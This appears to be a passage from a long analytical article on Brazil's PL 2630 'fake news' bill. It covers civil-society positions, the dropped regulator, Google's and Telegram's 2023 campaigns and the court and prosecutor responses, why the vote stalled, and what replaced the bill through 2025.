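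### What had changed since 2020

The clearest change was on paid content. In 2020 Intervozes and the Coalition had wanted platforms to share liability only when they failed to identify the advertiser. By April 2023 the Coalition held that companies should share responsibility for harm from any boosted or monetised content, because they had already reviewed it and chosen to profit from it. The draft was narrower, covering paid distribution but not, for example, a video whose maker receives a share of the advertising revenue. It also required identity documents from every advertiser, as Intervozes had proposed, but identifying the advertiser no longer protected the platform from liability. Intervozes is not known to have issued a separate statement explaining the shift on liability.

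The Coalition also wanted stronger supervision than it had in 2020. In its note that year, it relied on a code of conduct coordinated by CGI.br, but in 2023 it wanted a new public body with powers to enforce the law.

Intervozes still said that no duty of care should make companies examine private messages. Article 41 met this demand by applying the rules on risk, liability and moderation only to channels open to the public. Silva also left out the Senate's tracing mandate. Under his Article 42, a court could order an app to preserve and disclose enough information to identify the first account that other users had reported for sending a given piece of illegal content, but the app did not have to record everyone's forwards in advance.

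The Coalition got less of what it wanted on data retention. It had opposed making platforms keep possible evidence for a year after removing a post, arguing that they would collect more information about people with no connection to a crime. Article 46 required platforms to keep removed material and the related user data for six months.

### Religious speech

Opponents also said that the bill would censor religious texts. Article 1 of Silva's draft ruled out restrictions on religious expression, and Article 3 listed the full presentation of a religion's dogmas and sacred books among the law's principles. The Coalition called the accusation a lie spread to defeat the bill.

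The duty of care covered racism, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that the racism law also applies to homophobia and transphobia, with an exception for preaching that does not amount to hate speech. Platforms would have had to judge which preaching fell within the exception, and might have removed lawful sermons to be safe. The Coalition replied that religious freedom, like freedom of expression, is not absolute and does not permit violent speech against vulnerable groups. It thus defended the legal limit but did not show that moderators would apply it correctly.

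The Coalition was also reluctant to support Article 33, which extended parliamentary immunity to social media posts, because it considered the existing guarantee in the Constitution sufficient.

### Payment for journalism

Article 32 still required platforms to pay for journalism, a duty Intervozes had tried and failed to have removed in 2021. A news company would qualify if it had existed for at least two years, regularly produced original journalism, and had a physical address and a responsible editor in Brazil. Companies could negotiate with platforms alone or together. Later regulation would set out how to calculate payments and settle disputes, and would have to protect small and medium-sized outlets.

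Eleven news company associations supported payment. In April, Ramênia Vieira, an executive coordinator of Intervozes, told Desinformante that the clause could strengthen monopolies and that the subject belonged in another bill, repeating the collective's objections of 2020. She also wanted a broader range of communicators to benefit. The Coalition was more willing to work with the clause. In its text of 1 May, it said that all news companies should receive payment and that the law should settle the details so that large outlets did not take most of the money.

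The journalists' federation, Fenaj, preferred a tax on platforms' revenue to finance a journalism fund. In May, after the Chamber had called off the vote on PL 2630, the deputy Jandira Feghali tried to move payments to journalists and artists into a separate bill, as Congresso em Foco reported.

### The missing regulator

An earlier version of Silva's text included an autonomous body to supervise the platforms. Opponents called it a "Ministry of Truth", and Silva removed it under pressure before presenting the draft of 27 April. He missed one reference in the annex, which still required companies to report on measures ordered by "the independent regulator".

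A column in Congresso em Foco answered the accusation by pointing out that the proposed body could not order anyone to remove content, only check that companies met their legal duties and penalise them if they did not. But a regulator could influence speech without that power. If it could open a security protocol, it could choose the subjects on which platforms became liable after a complaint, giving them reason to remove posts on those subjects. The objection was therefore a good argument for making the body independent of the government.

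After the regulator was removed, the draft still provided for fines, data requests and security protocols, but it did not specify who would be responsible for them. CGI.br could write guidelines, approve codes of conduct and analyse risk reports, but had no power to punish. Courts could still enforce the rules on paid content and moderation. The broader duties depended on later regulation, and in Brazil the president issues the decrees that put laws into effect. Dropping the independent regulator might therefore have given the government more influence over enforcement, which opponents said they feared.

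Anatel, the telecommunications agency, was one candidate to fill the gap. Its president, Carlos Baigorri, said that no other existing body was better suited to the work. Silva thought a specialised body would be more appropriate, but called Anatel the strongest option because it met the least resistance in the Chamber. Tavares opposed the choice on behalf of Intervozes, citing the agency's record and responsibilities. The Coalition argued that Anatel dealt with infrastructure, had no expertise in freedom of expression, had supervised telephone companies poorly and had resisted the participation of civil society. It also opposed giving the role to a ministry, because the government of the day could abuse it.

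The Coalition wanted a body with its own budget and administrative autonomy, and a multisectoral council with decision-making power. CGI.br would issue guidelines, and the new body would enforce them. Blocking a platform would require an absolute majority of a panel of judges, whereas Article 47 treated suspension as an administrative penalty. Flávia Lefèvre, who was on the Coalition's side, had criticised even the version with a supervisory body, telling Brasil de Fato that its monitoring structure was inadequate and would leave civil society, academics and companies under-represented.

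In May 2023 the digital law commission of the Brazilian Bar Association proposed a compromise. The law would be enforced by a council drawn from the three branches of government, Anatel, the competition and data protection authorities and the Bar. CGI.br would carry out studies and organise debates, and a self-regulatory body set up by the platforms would decide individual moderation cases. Sala de Articulação contra Desinformação, a network of civil-society groups, accepted this arrangement in its joint statement *Acordos mínimos pró-regulação das plataformas digitais no Brasil* (2023) until Brazil could create a specialised regulator. Its condition was that academics and civil society, including journalism and human rights organisations, have a formal way to take part in the council's work.

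## May 2023 to 2024: the Google and Telegram campaigns and the stalling of the bill

The Chamber planned to vote on Silva's draft on 2 May 2023, a week after approving urgency. Lira, the Speaker, later regretted the gap, saying it had given the technology companies eight days to pressure deputies.

### Google's campaign

Google had already opposed the bill in 2022, when Fabio Coelho, its head in Brazil, signed two blog posts against it in March and April, around the time of the first urgency vote. On 24 April 2023, Congresso em Foco reported that Google was paying to promote a manifesto for postponing the new vote. The next day YouTube, which Google owns, placed a notice in the tool that creators use to manage their channels. The notice warned of a "negative impact for creators" and linked to a text saying that fear of liability would lead the platform to remove posts aggressively. YouTube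 also e-mailed creators and encouraged them to use the hashtag #MaisDebate2630 ("more debate"). One creator told *Folha de S.Paulo* that the notice felt like "a kind of coercion" because it came from a company that creators depend on for their income.

On 1 May, a public holiday, Google put a line on its search page saying that the bill could "increase confusion about what is true or false in Brazil". The line linked to a blog post by Marcelo Lacerda, Google's director of government relations. Google argued that the clause on payment for journalism defined journalism so loosely that platforms would have to pay sites that merely posed as news outlets. This concern was fair, since a propaganda site with an editor, an address and two years of output might have met the draft's conditions. But it applied to only one clause, and Google presented it on the search page as an effect of the whole bill.

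Google also bought advertising on the networks of its rival Meta. Fonseca (2023), of the investigative news agency Agência Pública, found that Google had spent more than R$670,000 on Facebook and Instagram since April, all of it on posts against the bill. It spent more than R$470,000 of this in the week from 30 April to 6 May. Google's previous campaign there, in November 2022, had cost less than R$100. The new campaign targeted groups including business owners, lawyers, judges, local councillors and civil servants. Half of its advertisements in the last week ran without the label that Meta requires for political content.

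Google spent more elsewhere. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) puts Google's total spending between 27 April and 2 May at more than US$350,000, including about US$111,000 for a full page in *Folha*. Spotify ran some of the advertisements, then stopped because its rules forbid political advertising.

### The NetLab study

NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, examined Google's search results for the bill. Justice Alexandre de Moraes quotes the study at length in *Inquérito 4.781*, a Supreme Court order of 2 May. Between 23 and 28 April, the researchers searched for the bill anonymously through a VPN so that they would get the results shown to a generic Brazilian user with no search history. Google's blog post appeared among the main unpaid results, alongside news sites and the official pages of Congress. The first page also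 included openly partisan sites, one of which was campaigning against the bill.

On 29 April a search for "pl 2630" returned an advertisement that Google had placed for its own post. The advertisement's title called the bill the "Censorship Bill". Google also suggested related questions such as "What is the Censorship Bill?". NetLab concluded that the data "suggest" Google was using search results to turn users against the bill.

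The researchers recorded what appeared on the screen, but not why. Many people were discussing Google's post, and a neutral ranking could have placed it near the top. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a comparison, for example with other search engines or with results for a similar bill, and the passages that Moraes quotes contain none. The suggested questions might also have reflected what people were typing. According to *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*, an analysis by the communication school FGV ECMI, right-wing profiles opposed to the bill accounted for about 73 per cent of Twitter interactions about it. NetLab held that users' most common questions did not contain the word "censorship", which would count against the idea that the suggestions reflected users' searches, but only Google had complete search data.

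In a later filing to the Supreme Court, Google denied ever favouring particular content. It said that nobody can pay to change the order of unpaid results, and that it had never used the term "Censorship Bill" in its statements. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the advertisement of 29 April. Google's lawyers argued before CADE, the competition authority, that NetLab had drawn conclusions from isolated examples without a documented sample.

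That is a serious objection to the claim about rankings, but it does not affect NetLab's findings from Meta's advertising library. Google had not labelled its advertisements against the bill as political. Meta reclassified one and stopped it, and Google then ran the same advertisement again, still without the label.

### The official reactions

Federal prosecutors were the first to act. In *Despacho*, issued on the evening of 1 May, the São Paulo prosecutor Yuri Corrêa da Luz (2023) gave Google and Meta ten days to explain themselves. Luz took no position on the bill. He wrote that companies facing regulation are free to lobby deputies and pay for advertising, but he was concerned that they might also be using channels that only they controlled, without telling users. He asked Google how it had ranked results about the bill and requested the internal documents behind its notice to YouTube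 creators.

Shortly after noon on 2 May, the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) issued an order against Google. Senacon (2023) accepted that companies may comment on laws that affect them, but argued that the line on the search page was an unmarked advertisement. It told Google to label such messages and to disclose any interference in search results about the bill. It also gave Google two hours to publish a notice explaining its commercial interest, with a fine of R$1 million for every hour of delay. Senacon added that CADE could punish the conduct as an abuse of a dominant position if the evidence confirmed it, and CADE opened its own case.

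Google removed the link soon after the secretariat announced its measures, according to Cleber Toledo's news report *Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor exige que Google também divulgue argumentos*. Google later told the Supreme Court that its search page is not advertising space, because it never sells the space and uses it for its own messages, such as those on vaccination or the death of Pelé. Anyone who clicked on the link could see that the argument was Google's, but people who only read its text saw an unsigned claim on a page that most Brazilians use to look things up. Senacon had a reasonable case for a label, although it belongs to the Ministry of Justice and the government wanted the bill passed.

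About three hours later, Moraes gave Google, Meta, Spotify and Brasil Paralelo, a right-wing video producer that had also advertised against the bill, one hour to remove all advertisements and Google blog texts attacking it. The fine for not complying was R$150,000 per hour for each advertisement. He also ordered the police to question the heads of the four companies within five days. Moraes accepted that lobbying is lawful, but wrote that the companies' methods might amount to an abuse of economic power and might help the "digital militias" he was already investigating.

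The order shows signs of haste. In it, Moraes asked for search data from "20 May to 2 May 2023", an impossible period that also appears in Luz's letter from the day before, so he probably copied some of the questions. Moraes had also been involved with the bill himself, having taken his own suggestions for it to the presidents of both houses. His order removed Google's argument, which Senacon's order would have left in place with a label.

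### Telegram's message

On 9 May, a week after the planned vote, Telegram sent a message against the bill to its users in Brazil. *A message from Telegram Brazil*, the English text in The Rio Times, says that democracy was "under attack", that the government would gain censorship powers and that Telegram might have to leave the country. Telegram also complained that a recent revision had added more than 20 articles without wide debate.

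Some of Telegram's claims had some basis. Silva's draft had 24 more articles than the Senate's text, and it listed temporary suspension of a service among the administrative penalties, which need no court order. But Telegram also claimed that apps would have to remove facts or opinions that the government considered "unacceptable", a power the draft did not contain. The draft's duty of care covered listed crimes and the obstruction of health measures, and applied only to public channels. Telegram's manifesto also named Google and Meta. Both denied taking part and said they had not authorised the use of their names, Congresso em Foco reported.

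Luz gave Telegram ten days to respond and, according to The Brazilian Report's *Telegram moves against Fake News Bill*, demanded the name of whoever had made the decision. Lira filed a criminal complaint against representatives of Google and Telegram on the same day. On 10 May, Moraes ordered Telegram to delete the message and publish a retraction, and threatened to suspend the app for 72 hours if it refused. He also told the police to take statements from Telegram's representatives within 48 hours, Congresso em Foco reported. Telegram published the retraction.

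Silva supported the intervention, telling Brasil de Fato that companies could join the public debate "within the rules". Coutinho and Kira, who had analysed the draft that spring, argued in JOTA's *O caso Telegram* (2023) that platforms were entitled to oppose the bill and that the court's reaction was disproportionate, though they considered Telegram's tactics questionable. Their criticism is more credible because they were not defending the company. Deputies could answer the message publicly, and Silva did so from the floor of the Chamber within hours. A court order compelling a company to retract its opinion of a bill also lends support to the company's warning about censorship.

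The prosecutor general's request led to a new Supreme Court inquiry, in which Coelho and Lacerda gave evidence on 15 June. One of the suspected crimes was an attempt to abolish the democratic rule of law. The request also alleged that Google's campaign had disrupted legislative work by sending too many people to the Chamber's website. Google replied that the crime requires violence or a serious threat, and that it was not responsible for the capacity of the Chamber's servers. The wording of the law supports Google's first argument, since advertisements and blog posts are neither violence nor serious threats. The suspected consumer offences fitted the facts better, though Google maintained that it was expressing an institutional opinion and not selling anything.

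Agência Pública reports that the investigations stalled. They are not known to have led to a conviction.

### Intervozes and the companies' power

Intervozes is not known to have issued its own statement on the two campaigns in May 2023. Tavares's remarks to Desinformante that month were about moderation and the regulator. Renata Mielli, the coordinator of CGI.br, called Telegram's message "lamentable" in an interview with Brasil de Fato, but she was not speaking for Intervozes.

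The clearest evidence of Intervozes's view is from the seminar it held with the Coalition in São Paulo on 5 and 6 December 2023. According to Intervozes's published summary, speakers on economic regulation warned that the debate on regulation was unequal because platforms took part in it while also "distributing and boosting" speech against regulation. They gave PL 2630 as the example. Ana Mielke of Intervozes said that large platforms could now be considered the public sphere itself and had to be regulated for that reason.

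One can make this complaint about market power and still accept that companies have a right to argue. A newspaper may publish an editorial against a bill, and its readers can buy another paper, but when Google publishes one on its search page, most Brazilians would use that same search engine to find the opposing view. If that is the problem, the remedy is to make the company identify its message, stop it from favouring itself in search results, or reduce its share of the market. Forcing it to remove or retract its opinion makes sense only if it had no right to give one, and neither Senacon nor the prosecutor claimed that.

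The proposals at the seminar were about market structure. One would stop a single group from owning messaging, social networking and search services together, much as Intervozes had wanted in 2009 to stop companies from owning several kinds of media. Another would separate hosting posts from recommending them, so that users of one platform could choose a different company to select what they see. Under these proposals, Google could still have published Lacerda's post, but it would have had less control over who saw it.

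According to the summary, the participants agreed that PL 2630's rules on company procedures were a great advance but not enough to limit the platforms' power. They also agreed that regulation should proceed in stages, and that nobody had yet found a way to trace messages without endangering privacy. The summary lists the duty of care among the subjects needing further debate. The working group leaned towards splitting the bill, "but with objections". Mielke edited the summary and Intervozes published it, but it presents the joint results of the meeting.

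### Why the Chamber never voted

On 2 May, Silva asked to take the bill off the agenda so that he could incorporate suggestions, and Lira agreed. Agência Pública reports that the real reason was a lack of votes. Its evidence includes the "Censorship Scoreboard", a website that recorded how deputies said they would vote:

| Date | In favour | Against | Undecided or not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2023 | 236 | 193 | 84 |
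| 29 April 2023 | 223 | 228 | 62 |

*Boletim da Liberdade*, a news site opposed to the bill, ran the scoreboard and listed only deputies who had posted their position on social media. The scoreboard probably overstated the swing, because the site was also urging people to put pressure on the bill's supporters. But its dates show that the bill lost its majority before Google's line appeared on the search page and ten days before Telegram's message, so neither can have caused the loss. The YouTube campaign, Google's first advertisements and Meta's lobbying came early enough to have contributed.

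Removing the proposed regulator does not seem to have won Silva many votes, since declared opposition still grew in the two days after he presented the draft. Opponents continued to attack the bill as censorship, and supporters had to defend a law that did not say who would enforce it.

Most of the organised opposition came from the right and the evangelical caucus. The caucus had its own reasons to distrust the bill, but it also received help from Meta. Agência Pública found that Meta lobbyists met two caucus members, Sóstenes Cavalcante and Pastor Eurico, in the week of 20 April. Cavalcante received a Meta document arguing that the duty of care could lead platforms to remove Bible verses such as Leviticus 20:13, which prescribes death for sex between men. Eli Borges, then the leader of the caucus, said he mobilised "the entire religious segment" after hearing the argument. Three sources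 inside Meta confirmed the company's role.

Lobbying and religious opposition are complementary explanations, since Meta supplied an argument and the caucus had the votes. Cavalcante said his side had regarded the companies as enemies for taking down its pages, and that the dispute over PL 2630 improved relations.

Agência Pública's investigation is the best evidence on the lobbying because it draws on entry records, internal messages and document metadata. It counted 203 recorded visits to the Chamber by technology lobbyists between February and June 2023. It also traced at least 12 amendments, suggested in April 2022, to an employee of an institute funded by industry associations. This shows access and authorship, but not how many deputies changed their minds. Some lobbyists told reporters that they had killed the bill, but their claim needs caution because lobbyists can earn a bonus for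 blocking a bill. Globo, Brazil's largest media group, was lobbying on the other side for payments to news companies.

Other studies add less about cause. Falavigno and Kuhn (2024) attribute delays and changes to heavy lobbying, but their case study relies on published literature and cannot separate the companies' influence from that of their allies. *Brazil*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, describes an aggressive campaign to dilute and derail the bill. Coutinho and Kira point out that policymakers may defer to platforms for fear that, once regulated, they will innovate or invest less, a form of influence that visitor records would miss. FGV ECMI found that Google's intervention also mobilised supporters of the bill, though they still attracted far less engagement than its opponents.

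Urgency had passed with 238 votes in a Chamber of 513, so a few dozen defections were enough to defeat the bill. Feghali's attempt in May to split off the payments to journalists and artists did not bring PL 2630 back to a vote. In December, Congresso em Foco reported that Silva still hoped for a vote early in 2024. Paulo Rená of the Coalition was more doubtful at the São Paulo seminar. Band Amazonas quotes him as saying that the bill would return because 2024 was an election year, and that the "fanciful" idea that a law could prevent disinformation altogether would return with it.

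The bill returned to the news in April 2024, when Elon Musk, the owner of X, threatened to defy orders from Moraes to block accounts. Supporters of regulation saw this as a reason to vote on the bill. Lira instead announced that PL 2630 had become too contaminated by the dispute over censorship to pass, and that a working group would start again. He set up the group in June, but it produced no text for a vote. Musk's clash with the court helps explain the timing of Lira's decision, but by then the bill had gone almost a year without a majority.

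### What took the bill's place

In January 2025, after Meta announced that it would loosen its moderation rules, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) sent proposals to a public hearing held by the federal government's legal office. The coalition argued that the government had a fundamental role in leading the approval of a new legal framework.

The Supreme Court acted before Congress did, ruling in June 2025 that Article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional. Except in cases such as defamation, a platform can now be liable without a court order if it ignores a user's notice about an illegal post. The court presumes platforms liable for boosted content and artificial distribution networks unless they show that they acted diligently and in reasonable time. It also created a duty to prevent the mass circulation of content involving certain serious crimes, including attacks on democracy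 and crimes against children. Under this duty, a company is liable for systemic failures, not for a single missed post. The old rule still applies to private messaging.

The duty and the rule on paid posts closely resemble Silva's draft. The ruling on boosted content also brought the law closer to what the Coalition had wanted in 2023, but making platforms liable for ordinary posts after notice went against its demand to leave the Marco Civil unchanged. The court did not create a regulator and called on Congress to legislate.

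In August 2025, a video by the influencer Felca about the sexualisation of minors online caused a public outcry. *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais* (Görgen, 2025) lists it among the events that revived the debate on regulation, along with the court's ruling and pressure from the United States. Congress passed Law 15,211, signed that September, which requires digital services to protect children and adolescents, and the government put the data protection authority in charge of enforcing it. The 2023 seminar had identified child protection as a gap in PL 2630 and favoured legislating in stages. Some on the right also called the new law censorship, and in 2026 a council that advises Congress considered a proposal to repeal it, according to Senado Federal.

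Also in September 2025, the government sent Congress a bill on competition in digital markets that would give CADE new powers over the largest platforms. The bill addresses the concentration that speakers at the seminar had criticised, but not content moderation. Intervozes is not known to have published a separate position on the court's ruling, the children's law or this bill.
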